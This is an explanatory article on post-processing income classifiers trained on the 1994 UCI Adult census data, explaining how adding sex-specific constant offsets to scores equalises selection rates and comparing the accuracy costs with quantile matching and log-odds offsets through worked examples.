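# Can Adjusting Scores by Sex Equalise Income Classifications, and at What Cost?

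## What does an income classifier predict, and why do its results differ by sex?

An income classifier is a statistical model that uses facts about a person, such as age, schooling and occupation, to estimate how likely their income is to exceed a fixed amount. Researchers fit the model to records of people whose income they know, then apply it to people whose income they don't. The best-studied case uses US survey records from 1994 and a threshold of $50,000 a year. On those records, a typical model labels men as high earners about three times as often as women. One simple adjustment adds a constant to one sex's scores, or subtracts one from the other's, so that both sexes receive the label at the same rate. Judging this adjustment requires some idea of why the gap exists.

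### The Adult data

The records come from *Adult* (1996), also called Census Income, a public file on 48,842 people in the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Barry Becker extracted it from census data, and he and Ronny Kohavi, both then at Silicon Graphics, donated it. Their documentation gives the source only as a "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several products. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues matched the file's columns, one at a time, against more than 400 candidate variables. They identified the source as the 1994 annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to produce the official US unemployment figures.

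According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), Census Bureau interviewers asked the questions in person or by telephone. Becker then kept only people aged 17 or over who had an income above $100 and worked at least one hour a week, which excludes people without work. This left 32,650 men and 16,192 women. For each person, the file gives age, type of employer, education (as both a category and a number), marital status, occupation, position in the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, native country and a survey weight. The classifier predicts whether a person's income exceeds $50,000.

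"Earns" is an imprecise word for what the label measures. A note on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), a larger related dataset, implies that Adult's label came from adjusted gross income, a tax concept, while the larger dataset used total personal income. Respondents also tend to under-report income, as Fabris and colleagues mention, and about 7% of the records have missing values.

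The $50,000 threshold was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. Ding and colleagues put it at the 76th percentile of all incomes and the 89th percentile among women. The classifier therefore has to identify roughly the top quarter of all earners, and roughly the top ninth among women.

Becker and Kohavi meant the Adult file as a general test for learning algorithms, and fairness researchers adopted it later, partly by accident. The earliest fairness paper that Ding and colleagues found using it dates from 2009 and used the file partly because it has columns for sex and race. A much-cited paper of 2013 used it again, to test a method for making two groups' rates of positive labels equal, and the main software toolkits for fairness now include it as a standard example. Fabris and colleagues went through 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult.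 The COMPAS data on reoffending by criminal defendants in Florida came second, with 81. They explain that once a few influential papers had used these datasets, later authors had good reason to test on the same ones. They also grant that the data have some real merits, since the records come from actual people and include protected traits, and the outcome differs between groups, which gives a fairness method something to correct.

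Researchers still use the Adult dataset despite considerable criticism. Fabris and colleagues call its prediction task "contrived" because guessing income from social facts has little evident use, and Ding and colleagues built replacement datasets from newer census surveys. Yet *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found Adult in 48 of the studies it covered, more than any other dataset, and *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) criticises the field for still relying on the same few flawed files. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), which tests large language models as tools for reducing bias, draws two of its six tasks from Adult, one for sex and one for race. Most of the evidence on how correcting by sex affects income classifications comes from Adult.

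### From a score to a label

Anna, a hypothetical woman in the file, is 38, married, has a college degree, works full time in an office and has no income from investments. From these facts, a trained classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a person like her earns more than $50,000. In this example, Anna's score is 0.4.

The user of the classifier chooses a cut-off and labels everyone whose score reaches it a high earner. The usual cut-off is 0.5. If the scores are good estimates of the probability that someone is a high earner, this cut-off produces the fewest mistakes overall, because each person gets the label that is more likely to be correct. Anna's score is below 0.5, so she gets the label "lower earner", which is the best guess about her but still has a 40% chance of being wrong.

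Two rates describe a group as a whole. The selection rate is the share of the group that the classifier labels as high earners, which does not include Anna. The base rate is the share whose income is above $50,000 according to the data, which may well include her. Much of what follows depends on the difference between these two rates.

### How large the gap is

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, puts the base rate of high income at 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women. *FairTest* (2015) gives the corresponding low-income shares as 70% of men and 89% of women. Published figures vary slightly because some researchers use only part of the file or drop incomplete records. *The Adult dataset*, the University of Toronto's copy of the original documentation, puts the overall share of high earners at 23.93%, or 24.78% without the incomplete records.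 The base rates amount to roughly 9,900 men and 1,800 women above the income threshold. Men make up two-thirds of the file and about 85% of its high earners.

Researchers measure a gap of this kind in two ways. Write *q*<sub>m</sub> for the men's rate and *q*<sub>w</sub> for the women's:

- difference = *q*<sub>m</sub> − *q*<sub>w</sub>
- ratio = *q*<sub>w</sub> / *q*<sub>m</sub>

Applied to a classifier's selection rates, the difference is what Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call the Calders-Verwer gap, and the ratio is the quantity behind their "p-% rule". Selection rates are equal when the difference is 0 or, which comes to the same thing, when the ratio is 1. The literature calls that condition statistical or demographic parity. (A ratio below 0.8 has a special standing in US employment law.)

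Both measures also apply to the base rates, before anyone trains a model. The difference is 30.4 − 10.9 = 19.5 percentage points, which *FAHT* (2019), a paper on decision trees, reports as a "discrimination level" of 19.45%. The difference alone doesn't establish discrimination, since unequal incomes may have many causes. The ratio is 10.9 / 30.4, or 0.36. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at 0.3597, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.343 to 0.377, so sampling error is a minor concern.

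A gap can look small by one measure and large by the other. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5. Rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten points, yet their ratio is much closer to 1, at 0.89. Few people in Adult, and very few women, are high earners, so small changes in the women's rate change the ratio a lot.

### How a cut-off can widen it

Even an accurate classifier often doesn't reproduce the gap between the sexes in its data when the cut-off is 0.5. A made-up example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women shows why. Suppose there are only three possible scores and each is exactly right, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 are high earners, and likewise for the two lower scores.

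| Score | Men | Women | High earners among the men | High earners among the women | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 240 | 60 | 192 | 48 | high earner |
| 0.4 | 270 | 155 | 108 | 62 | lower earner |
| 0 | 490 | 785 | 0 | 0 | lower earner |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 110 | |

The base rates are 30% for men and 11% for women, close to the real ones, with a ratio of 0.37. But the classifier labels only the top row as high earners, which gives selection rates of 24% and 6% and a ratio of 0.25. Everyone in the middle row, including Anna, has a 40% chance of being a high earner, which is below the cut-off, so the classifier labels them all as low earners. It therefore misses 108 of the 300 high-earning men and 62 of the 110 high-earning women. The share is larger for women because high-earning women in this example more often look like borderline cases. The classifier partly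 offsets these misses by wrongly labelling a few people in the top row as high earners, but more of them are men.

The difference has shrunk slightly, from 19 points to 18. Whether the gap "widened" therefore depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference, and the same is true of real models. Besse and colleagues trained four kinds of model with the usual cut-off, and every one had a lower ratio than the data. A random forest in Holistic AI's *Fair Classification in US Census Data*, a software tutorial, has a ratio of 0.34 but a difference of only 17.4 points. These results are not mathematically inevitable. If every score were 0 or 1 and always right, selection rates would equal base rates. A group with many members just above 0.5 would have a selection rate higher than its base rate.

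The same table illustrates the remaining measures. The true positive rate is the share of actual high earners whom the classifier labels as high earners, which is 64% for men (192 of 300) and 44% for women (48 of 110). The false positive rate is the share of actual lower earners wrongly labelled as high earners, here 7% of the men and 1% of the women. Precision is the share of people labelled as high earners who are high earners, which is 80% for both sexes. Calibration means that among people with a score of *p*, a share *p* are high earners, checked separately for women and men. The example is calibrated by construction. A classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated for both sexes and still miss a much larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

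### Where the gap does and doesn't come from

The shortage of women in the data does not seem to explain the difference in results by sex. Besse and colleagues repeated their experiment with 16,192 randomly chosen men, as many as there are women, and the results hardly changed. They also deleted the sex column and retrained. Neither the ratio nor the accuracy changed much, which they attributed to the other columns carrying the same information. This is plausible because the column for position in the household includes the values "Husband" and "Wife". According to Holistic AI, marital status is also the feature most strongly correlated with high income.

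The remaining explanation is that fewer women than men in the records had incomes above $50,000, and the training goal does little to reward identifying the women who did. Labelling everyone a lower earner would be correct for 89% of women but only 70% of men.

The gaps between groups also depend on the income threshold. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with exact incomes and moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, the gaps changed substantially. The size of the gap in Adult therefore partly reflects the choice of $50,000 as the threshold in the 1990s.

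### What someone might use the prediction for

The people in Adult answered a survey in 1994, and a model's label does not change what any bank or employer offers them. Unequal labels can harm people only if somebody acts on the labels, and researchers have imagined several ways this might happen.

Credit is the most popular example of how an income classifier might be used. Besse and colleagues treat the high-earner label as a stand-in for a successful loan application, though they admit that the forecast alone discriminates against nobody. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) also built a hypothetical finance example on the 1994 data, but said it would probably recommend collecting newer data for a real task. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) adds insurance premiums and the design of welfare programmes. Advertising is perhaps the most realistic use, because an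 advertiser usually cannot ask for a payslip, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, count targeted advertising among the most successful commercial applications of machine learning. Few people would mind missing an advertisement for expensive watches, but missing one for a job is more serious, and Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, cite findings that job-search sites showed better-paid jobs to men than to women.

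Barach uses the Adult dataset to study the screening of job applicants, substituting "income above $50,000" for "advance to the next round". This substitution is questionable because a person's present income is weak evidence of fitness for a particular job, and a model that favours applicants with higher incomes would carry existing pay gaps into hiring decisions.

Who gains from the label also depends on how it is used. A lender who trusts it approves Anna's neighbour and turns Anna down, and may lose money if the neighbour's label was a mistake. A welfare office screening for a means-tested benefit would treat the same high-income label as a reason to refuse. Women's low selection rate would then work in their favour, and the mistake to worry about would be labelling a poor applicant as rich. Lending, hiring and public benefits also come under different legal rules, so the same correction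 to the scores could be welcome in one setting and unlawful in another.

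## How does a constant offset equalise the classifications?

The correction leaves the classifier itself alone. It takes the finished scores, adds a constant *b* to every woman's score and then applies the usual cut-off *t*. A woman with score *s* becomes a high earner if

*s* + *b* ≥ *t*

Subtracting *b* from both sides turns this into *s* ≥ *t* − *b*. So adding *b* to women's scores gives every woman the same label as using a cut-off of *t* − *b* for women. Anna's score of 0.4 is below the cut-off of 0.5. Raising her score to 0.55 with an offset of 0.15, or lowering the cut-off for women to 0.35, classifies her as a high earner. Similarly, subtracting a constant *c* from men's scores is equivalent to using a cut-off of *t* + *c* for men.

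Researchers use both descriptions. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, write the offset as 0.5 minus the group's own cut-off. Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, lower the cut-off for the protected group directly and call the method a "shifted decision boundary". They tried it on three kinds of model, two of which don't produce probabilities. One of these adds up weighted votes from simple rules, and the other measures how far a person lies from a dividing surface. The shift still works because it only requires an order of people within each sex, which adding a constant never changes. Other adjustments preserve the order too. Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, point out that one can multiply a group's scores by a positive number as well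 as add a constant. Multiplying women's scores by 1.4 also puts Anna over the line, at 0.56.

A constant offset also follows from a more general theory. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) give each possible label a risk, the chance that the label is wrong. For a person with score *s*, the risk is 1 − *s* for "high earner" and *s* for "lower earner". They add a group-specific weight to each risk and choose the label with the smaller total. If a woman's two weights are *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>0</sub>, she is classified as a high earner when 1 − *s* + *w*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *s* + *w*<sub>0</sub>. This rearranges to *s* + (*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>1</sub>)/2 ≥ 0.5, so with only two labels the weights reduce to a single offset.

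### A worked example

A second invented example also has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but more distinct scores than the first. The scores are calibrated for both sexes.

| Score | Men | Women | Women's score + 0.15 | Men's score − 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 30 | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 170 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 170 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 200 | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| 0.02 | 300 | 550 | 0.17 | −0.28 |

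At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels 250 men (25%) and 80 women (8%) as high earners. Lipton and colleagues report the same selection rates for an ordinary classifier on the Adult data. Adding 0.15 to the women's scores moves only the 170 women at 0.4 above the cut-off, so both rates become 25%. Subtracting 0.3 from the men's scores instead moves the 170 men at 0.7 below the cut-off, so both rates become 8%. The two corrections differ in accuracy. Applying both would reverse the gap, with 25% of women and 8% of men selected.

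Some of the shifted scores, such as 105% and −28%, can't be probabilities of a high income. The labels are still usable, but anyone who wants to interpret the scores afterwards can't read them as probabilities.

### Finding the offset for a chosen rate

Suppose the aim is to label a share *q* of each sex as high earners. Rank the women from the highest score to the lowest, count down until a share *q* of them is above the line, and take the score of the last woman counted. That score is the women's cut-off. Statisticians call it the (1 − *q*) quantile of the women's scores, because a share 1 − *q* of women lie below it. Writing *Q*<sub>w</sub> and *Q*<sub>m</sub> for the quantiles of the two sexes, the offsets are

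- women: *b*<sub>w</sub> = *t* − *Q*<sub>w</sub>(1 − *q*)
- men: *b*<sub>m</sub> = *t* − *Q*<sub>m</sub>(1 − *q*)

A negative offset is a subtraction. If *q* is the rate men already have, men need no offset, and only the women's formula matters.

In the example, the target for women is 25%, so the offset depends on the 250th woman from the top. Her score is 0.4, which gives an offset of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10. The next score down is 0.2, so every offset from 0.10 up to (but not including) 0.30 produces the same labels. The offset of 0.15 is safer than 0.10, which would leave 170 women exactly on the cut-off, where a small rounding error could push them all below it. For men, the target is 8%, and the 80th man scores 0.9. The formula gives a subtraction of 0.4, but any subtraction above 0.2 and up to 0.4 produces the same labels. These ranges are wide because the example has only five different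 scores. A real model may produce thousands, in which case almost no offset other than the formula's would meet the target.

The target can also lie between the two current rates. A lender with money for 330 loans, the number of high-earner labels before any correction, would set *q* at 330 / 2,000, or 16.5%. This requires raising women's scores and lowering men's. When the groups differ in size, the rate that keeps the total constant is the average of the two current rates, weighted by group size. With twice as many men as women, as in Adult, it would be about 19%.

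### When people share a score

Neither group can be selected at exactly the 16.5% target, because the cut-off can fall only between groups of people with equal scores. The women's selection rate can be only 0%, 3%, 8%, 25%, 45% or 100%, and the men's only 0%, 8%, 25%, 45%, 70% or 100%. The offsets above could equalise the rates exactly because several values appear in both lists, which rarely happens in real data.

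Take a target of 20%. It calls for 200 women, but 80 women score above 0.4 and 170 score exactly 0.4. No offset can separate the 170, because adding a constant moves them all together. The choice is between a rate of 8% and one of 25%. To reach 20%, someone has to choose 120 of the 170 at random, which gives each of them a probability of

(*q* − share above the cut-off) / (share exactly on it) = (0.20 − 0.08) / 0.17 ≈ 0.71

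The men also need a lottery, because 80 are again above the line and only 120 places remain for the 170 men at 0.7.

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, include random tie-breaking in their definition of a cut-off. Each group has a cut-off and a probability that a person exactly on it gets the positive label. Xian and Zhao instead add a tiny random amount to the model's outputs, which breaks ties before the cut-off is applied. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) describes a rule that randomises labels for people near the cut-off as well as those exactly on it. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) applies the same idea by accepting only part of a "cell" of people who look identical to the classifier.

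How often tied scores matter depends on the model. Lipton and colleagues rule out ties in their proofs by assuming that scores vary continuously. Canetti and colleagues work with a limited set of scores, such as the COMPAS risk scores, because they consider this closer to practice. A decision tree gives everyone in the same branch an identical score, so large ties are normal. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, one of Fish and colleagues' models overfitted so badly that it gave almost everyone the same confidence value, which made the shift useless until they changed the model.

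When nearly all scores are different, the difficulty almost disappears. A rate can still miss its target slightly because the number of people must be whole, but with 16,192 women, rounding by half a person changes the rate by only about 0.003 percentage points. When many people share the same score, the options are to choose among them by lottery or accept a remaining gap between the rates. A lottery makes the rates equal, but it gives different labels to women with the same score, which may be hard to explain to those who lose.

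### One offset serves one cut-off

A more cautious lender might raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6. Even with 0.15 still added to the women's scores, the 170 women at 0.55 fall below the new cut-off, while the men at 0.7 stay above it. The selection rates return to 25% for men and 8% for women, the same as without the offset. At a very low cut-off of 0.1, the same offset overcorrects, labelling every woman a high earner but only 70% of men.

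A larger offset of 0.25 would have equalised the rates at cut-offs of both 0.5 and 0.6, but at a cut-off of 0.25 it would have selected all the women and 45% of the men. *AdapFair* (2024) warns that even small changes in the cut-off can make the rates unequal, because many people may have scores close to it. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) similarly criticises the usual measure of the gap for depending on one particular cut-off.

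Equal average scores don't guarantee equal classification rates at every threshold. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) calls equality of averages "weak" demographic parity, and *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* (Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon, 2019) calls it "mean score parity". In the example, the men's average score is 0.327 and the women's is 0.181. Adding the difference, 0.146, to every woman's score makes the averages identical and equalises the rates at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.6 the rates are still 25% and 8%.

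### Matching the whole distribution

The rates are equal at every cut-off only if the two sexes have the same distribution of scores, a condition that Jiang and colleagues call strong demographic parity. *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) also states this condition in terms of quantiles, requiring the woman at any rank to have the same score as the man at that rank.

Quantile matching achieves this directly by ranking the women and the men separately and giving each woman the score of the man at her rank. A woman at quantile *p* among women receives *Q*<sub>m</sub>(*p*), the men's score at that quantile. The top 80 men all have 0.9, so the top 80 women receive 0.9, and the next 170 women receive 0.7.

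| Woman's original score | Number of women | Score after matching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| 0.4 | 170 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.02 | 250 of 550, at random | 0.2 | +0.18 |
| 0.02 | the other 300 | 0.02 | 0 |

The last column shows that the adjustment a woman needs for the match depends on her rank, from nothing at the top to 0.3 in the middle. A constant offset gives every woman the same adjustment, so it can't produce the match.

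A linear rescaling, which uses a slope and a constant, still generally fails to match the two distributions. It can match two points, but the rest may not fall on the same line. For example, a new score of 0.1 + 1.5*s* correctly moves women at 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.7, but it moves a woman at 0.7 to 1.15 instead of 0.9. A line works only when the two distributions have the same shape and differ only in position and spread, as two bell curves might. This is unlikely for probabilities because they are limited to values between 0 and 1. If each sex has scores covering that whole range, matching must map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and the only line that does so leaves every score unchanged.

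Jiang and colleagues prove that the difference in selection rates, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, equals the average distance that the scores have to move in the best possible match. Both figures are 0.146 in the example. The constant offset of 0.15 completely removes the gap at the 0.5 cut-off, but it reduces the average gap only to about 0.094.

They also ask whether both groups should end up with the men's distribution, the women's, or one in between. They choose the one that changes the fewest labels on average across cut-offs, weighting each group by its size. With only two groups of unequal size, this is the larger group's own distribution, which in Adult is the men's.

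Their experiments compare constant offsets with quantile matching. They divided the Adult data into four groups by race and sex, and a bank marketing dataset into five age groups. Each figure below is the sum of the gaps between the groups' selection rates and the overall rate, first at a cut-off of 0.5 and then averaged over 100 cut-offs.

| Method | Adult, at 0.5 | Adult, all cut-offs | Bank, at 0.5 | Bank, all cut-offs |
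|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.413 | 0.426 | 0.135 | 0.134 |
| Constant offsets | 0.327 | 0.551 | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Quantile matching | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.020 |

On the bank data, constant offsets nearly removed the disparity at a cut-off of 0.5 but almost tripled the average disparity over all cut-offs. They also increased the average on Adult but reduced it in the invented example, so a constant offset can either increase or reduce the disparity at other cut-offs.

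The Adult figure at 0.5 is odd because Jiang and colleagues say their offsets ensure equal selection rates at that cut-off, yet most of the disparity remains. They took the group cut-offs from a method that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and that method aims at equal error rates or equal true positive rates. Cut-offs fitted to one of those goals would explain the result, so the figure is poor evidence about offsets fitted to equal selection rates.

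Someone who will only ever use one cut-off gets no better labels by matching the whole distribution of scores than by matching it at that cut-off. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) applies the mathematics of quantile matching directly to the labels, requiring each group's scores to map onto the possible labels in the same proportions. With two labels, the optimal map gives "high earner" to the top share *q* of each sex, which is again a sex-specific cut-off, with a lottery for ties.

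### Offsets on the log-odds

An offset can also shift the log-odds of a score, which avoids impossible probabilities such as 1.05. The odds of a score *s* are *s* / (1 − *s*), so a score of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Because log-odds can be any real number, adding a constant to them and converting back always gives a score between 0 and 1.

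To give women a cut-off of *c* while the nominal cut-off stays at *t*, the log-odds offset must be

ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)) − ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

When *t* = 0.5, the first term is 0, so a women's cut-off of 0.35 requires an offset of ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. This multiplies every woman's odds by about 1.86. The table compares this log-odds offset with adding 0.15 to the probability.

| Woman's original score | Probability + 0.15 | Log-odds + 0.62 |
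|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the two offsets label each woman identically, because both lower the women's cut-off to 0.35. The adjusted scores differ most at the extremes. The probability offset raises a woman with almost no chance of a high income from 0.02 to 0.17, while the log-odds offset raises her only to 0.04. Labels can also differ at other cut-offs. At 0.1, the probability offset selects every woman and the log-odds offset selects 45%, compared with 70% of men. Neither equalises the rates at 0.6, where both select 8% of women, because each is a single number tuned to one cut-off.

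It also has a simple meaning in logistic regression, the model that Jiang and colleagues corrected in their experiments. Logistic regression computes the log-odds as a sum:

log-odds = constant + *k*<sub>1</sub> × schooling + *k*<sub>2</sub> × weekly hours + … + *g* × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man)

Adding 0.62 to every woman's log-odds is the same as replacing *g* with *g* + 0.62 and leaving the other coefficients unchanged. If the model was trained without a sex column, the offset adds sex as an input. Retraining the model to produce equal rates is different because it could also change the weight on schooling or hours.

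Hardt and colleagues analyse an artificial case with this structure, in which the most accurate score is the sum of a group term and a personal measurement, on a scale proportional to the log-odds. Dropping the group term shifts everyone's score in a group by the same amount, so keeping the original score and moving each group's cut-off can give the same labels. They wanted to equalise error rates rather than selection rates, but the algebra is the same.

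Wei and colleagues offer a third transformation, a formula that raises or lowers scores smoothly, preserves their order within each sex and keeps them between 0 and 1. One setting raises a score of 0.02 to 0.04, 0.4 to 0.52 and 0.9 to 0.93, which is close to what the log-odds offset does. They designed the formula to equalise average scores while distorting the probabilities as little as possible, so equality at a given cut-off would need a separate check.

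### Setting the offset and checking it again

The quantile formula needs a sample of people with scores, and the training data are a poor choice. A model is fitted to the incomes of the people in its training data, so it tends to give them more extreme scores than it gives new people. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised its training records gives each person in them a score near 0 or 1. New applicants then receive many more scores in the middle, where the cut-offs lie. The remedy is to set the offset on people outside the training data and measure the result on a third group.

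The damage from ignoring this advice depends on the model and the amount of data. Fish and colleagues fitted their shift to give exact equality on the training data, then measured the gap on separate test data, averaging over ten random splits. On Adult, the shift reduced gaps of 17 to 20 percentage points to between 0.1 and 0.6 points. On the small German credit dataset, where the groups were younger and older applicants, the average gaps were under 3 points. But the standard deviation across splits ranged from 6 to 22 points, so a user with a single split could easily have ended up with a large gap.

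Sampling error accounts for part of such swings. If a cut-off for a selection rate *q* is set using *n* women, the rate among new women will typically miss *q* by about √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). For a rate of 25%, this is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 women and 4.3 points with 100. Using separate data does not remove this error, but using more data reduces it.

A carefully chosen offset can also fail because the population changes later. Suppose that next year's 1,000 women include only 100 with a score of 0.4, and that the other 70 now score 0.2, perhaps because fewer of them work full time. The men are as before. With the offset still at 0.15, the classifier selects 180 women, or 18%, against 25% of men. The scores may be as well calibrated as before, but the offset was based on the earlier distribution of women's scores. *AdapFair* raises the same concern about moving from one dataset to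 another.

Checking whether the selection rates are still equal is easier than most audits of a classifier. The rates depend only on people's scores and sex, so the user can recompute both, and the offset if necessary, as soon as the classifier has scored a new batch of applicants. Checking calibration takes longer because someone first has to find out what the applicants actually earn.

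## Is a constant offset the least costly way to equalise the rates?

If the scores are the true probabilities, the right pair of offsets, one for each sex, gives women and men the same selection rate with no more mistakes than any other method. An offset changes only the labels of people near the cut-off, where changing a label adds the fewest mistakes. A lender could also equalise the rates by approving randomly chosen women it had turned down, but that could change labels far from the cut-off.

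### The cost of one changed label

Take someone whose true probability of being a high earner is *p*. The label "high earner" is right with probability *p*, and "lower earner" with probability 1 − *p*. Switching from the likelier label to the other one lowers the expected number of correct labels by

|*p* − (1 − *p*)| = |2*p* − 1|

Switching a label at *p* = 0.5 loses no accuracy on average. Switching Anna's label, at 0.4, loses an average of 0.2 of a correct label, and switching the label of a woman at 0.02 loses 0.96. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, call this quantity the classifier's confidence and show that the total loss of accuracy is the sum of the confidences of all the changed labels, divided by the number of people. They connect this result with a finding that narrowing the gap between women and men in university admissions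 mostly affects applicants of borderline ability. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, prove that moving the cut-offs part of the way back from full equality recovers the same quantity, |2*p* − 1|, for each person whose label changes back.

In the five-score example, the uncorrected classifier gets 1,668 of 2,000 labels right on average, or 83.4%. Each method below equalises the rates by changing 170 labels.

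| Correction | Correct labels lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.4% |
| Select the 170 women at 0.4 | 170 × 0.2 = 34 | 81.7% |
| Select 85 women at 0.4 and drop 85 men at 0.7 | 17 + 34 = 51 | 80.9% |
| Drop the 170 men at 0.7 | 170 × 0.4 = 68 | 80.0% |
| Select 170 of the 920 rejected women by lottery | about 126 | 77.1% |

The third row shows the results for a lender who can fund exactly 330 loans. Equalising the rates reduces accuracy more here when the total is fixed, because half the changes then affect men whom the classifier had classified fairly confidently.

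### The optimal cut-offs

A changed label also has a benefit, which depends on the size of the group. Suppose there are *N* people, and women are a share *π*<sub>w</sub> of them. Selecting one more woman raises the women's rate by 1/(*π*<sub>w</sub>*N*) and lowers accuracy by (1 − 2*p*)/*N*. Dividing the second by the first gives a price, in points of accuracy per point of gap closed:

- selecting a woman: *π*<sub>w</sub>(1 − 2*p*)
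- dropping a man: *π*<sub>m</sub>(2*p* − 1)

The least costly route makes the cheapest changes first, whichever sex they come from, and stops when the rates meet. Call the price of the last change *λ*. Setting both prices equal to *λ* and solving for *p* gives the cut-offs:

- women: 1/2 − *λ*/(2*π*<sub>w</sub>)
- men: 1/2 + *λ*/(2*π*<sub>m</sub>)

Sex is the only personal characteristic in either formula, so a constant offset for each sex is enough. We add *λ*/(2*π*<sub>w</sub>) to every woman's score and subtract *λ*/(2*π*<sub>m</sub>) from every man's, keeping the cut-off at 0.5.

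*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves the rule by adapting the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on how to maximise a statistical test's detection rate for a fixed rate of false alarms. (One corollary omits the 2 that the paper's other formulas for the shift include.) Lipton and colleagues use the trade-off argument directly as an algorithm. They start from the most accurate labels, compute how much of the gap changing each one would close per unit of accuracy lost, and change the labels with the highest ratios first.

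In the example, each sex is half the population, so relabelling women who score 0.4 loses 0.1 points of accuracy for each point of the gap it closes, and relabelling men who score 0.7 loses 0.2. Closing the 17-point gap therefore loses 17 × 0.1 = 1.7 points of accuracy if the women are relabelled and 3.4 points if the men are, which agrees with the table. Setting *λ* at 0.15 puts the cut-offs at 0.35 for women and 0.65 for men. No man scores between 0.5 and 0.65, so the men's labels don't change.

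With real scores, some men almost always do fall in that range, so the correction that loses the least accuracy drops a few men as well as selecting more women. An offset for women alone is still the most accurate way to raise their rate to the men's existing rate, but it is generally not the most accurate way to make the rates equal. A user may well prefer it anyway, because nobody loses a favourable label. Lipton and colleagues show that sex-specific cut-offs also remain optimal when the total number of positive labels is fixed, or when no woman selected before the correction may lose her place.

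The smaller group's cut-off shifts more. Adult has about twice as many men as women, so classifying one more woman as a high earner changes the women's rate about twice as much as classifying one fewer man as a high earner changes the men's. It is therefore worth giving up twice as much accuracy to change a woman's classification. If *λ* were 0.1, the women's cut-off would fall by 0.15, to 0.35, and the men's would rise by 0.075, to 0.575.

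Optimisation textbooks call *λ* a Lagrange multiplier or dual variable. Raising *λ* can only push the women's rate up and the men's down, so a computer can find the right value by trying the middle of the possible range, discarding the half that can't contain the answer, and repeating. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, show that *λ* never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population. The smaller group's share is enough, because at *λ* = *π*<sub>w</sub> the women's cut-off reaches 0 and every woman is above it. For Adult this means that, with perfect scores, closing one point of the gap could never lower accuracy by more than about a third of a point.

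The same formulas with a smaller *λ* narrow the gap without closing it. The changes that lose the least accuracy come first, so halving the gap loses at most half as much accuracy as removing it. Zeng and colleagues prove this for the difference between the rates. Menon and Williamson (2017) reach the same conclusion in *The cost of fairness in classification*, but warn that their proof does not carry over to the ratio. A target ratio also leads to sex-specific cut-offs, though different ones.

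### Equal true positive rates

Some users would rather equalise the share of actual high earners whom the classifier finds. The price argument still works, but a woman with probability *p* now counts only to the extent that she is likely to be a high earner. Write *h*<sub>w</sub> for the share of the whole population who are high-earning women, and *h*<sub>m</sub> for high-earning men. The cut-offs become

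- women: 1 / (2 + *λ*/*h*<sub>w</sub>)
- men: 1 / (2 − *λ*/*h*<sub>m</sub>)

These also depend only on sex. Menon and Williamson describe the natural correction for equal selection rates as adding a constant to the scores, and the one for equal true positive rates as multiplying them by a constant. An offset of the right size gives the same labels as either correction.

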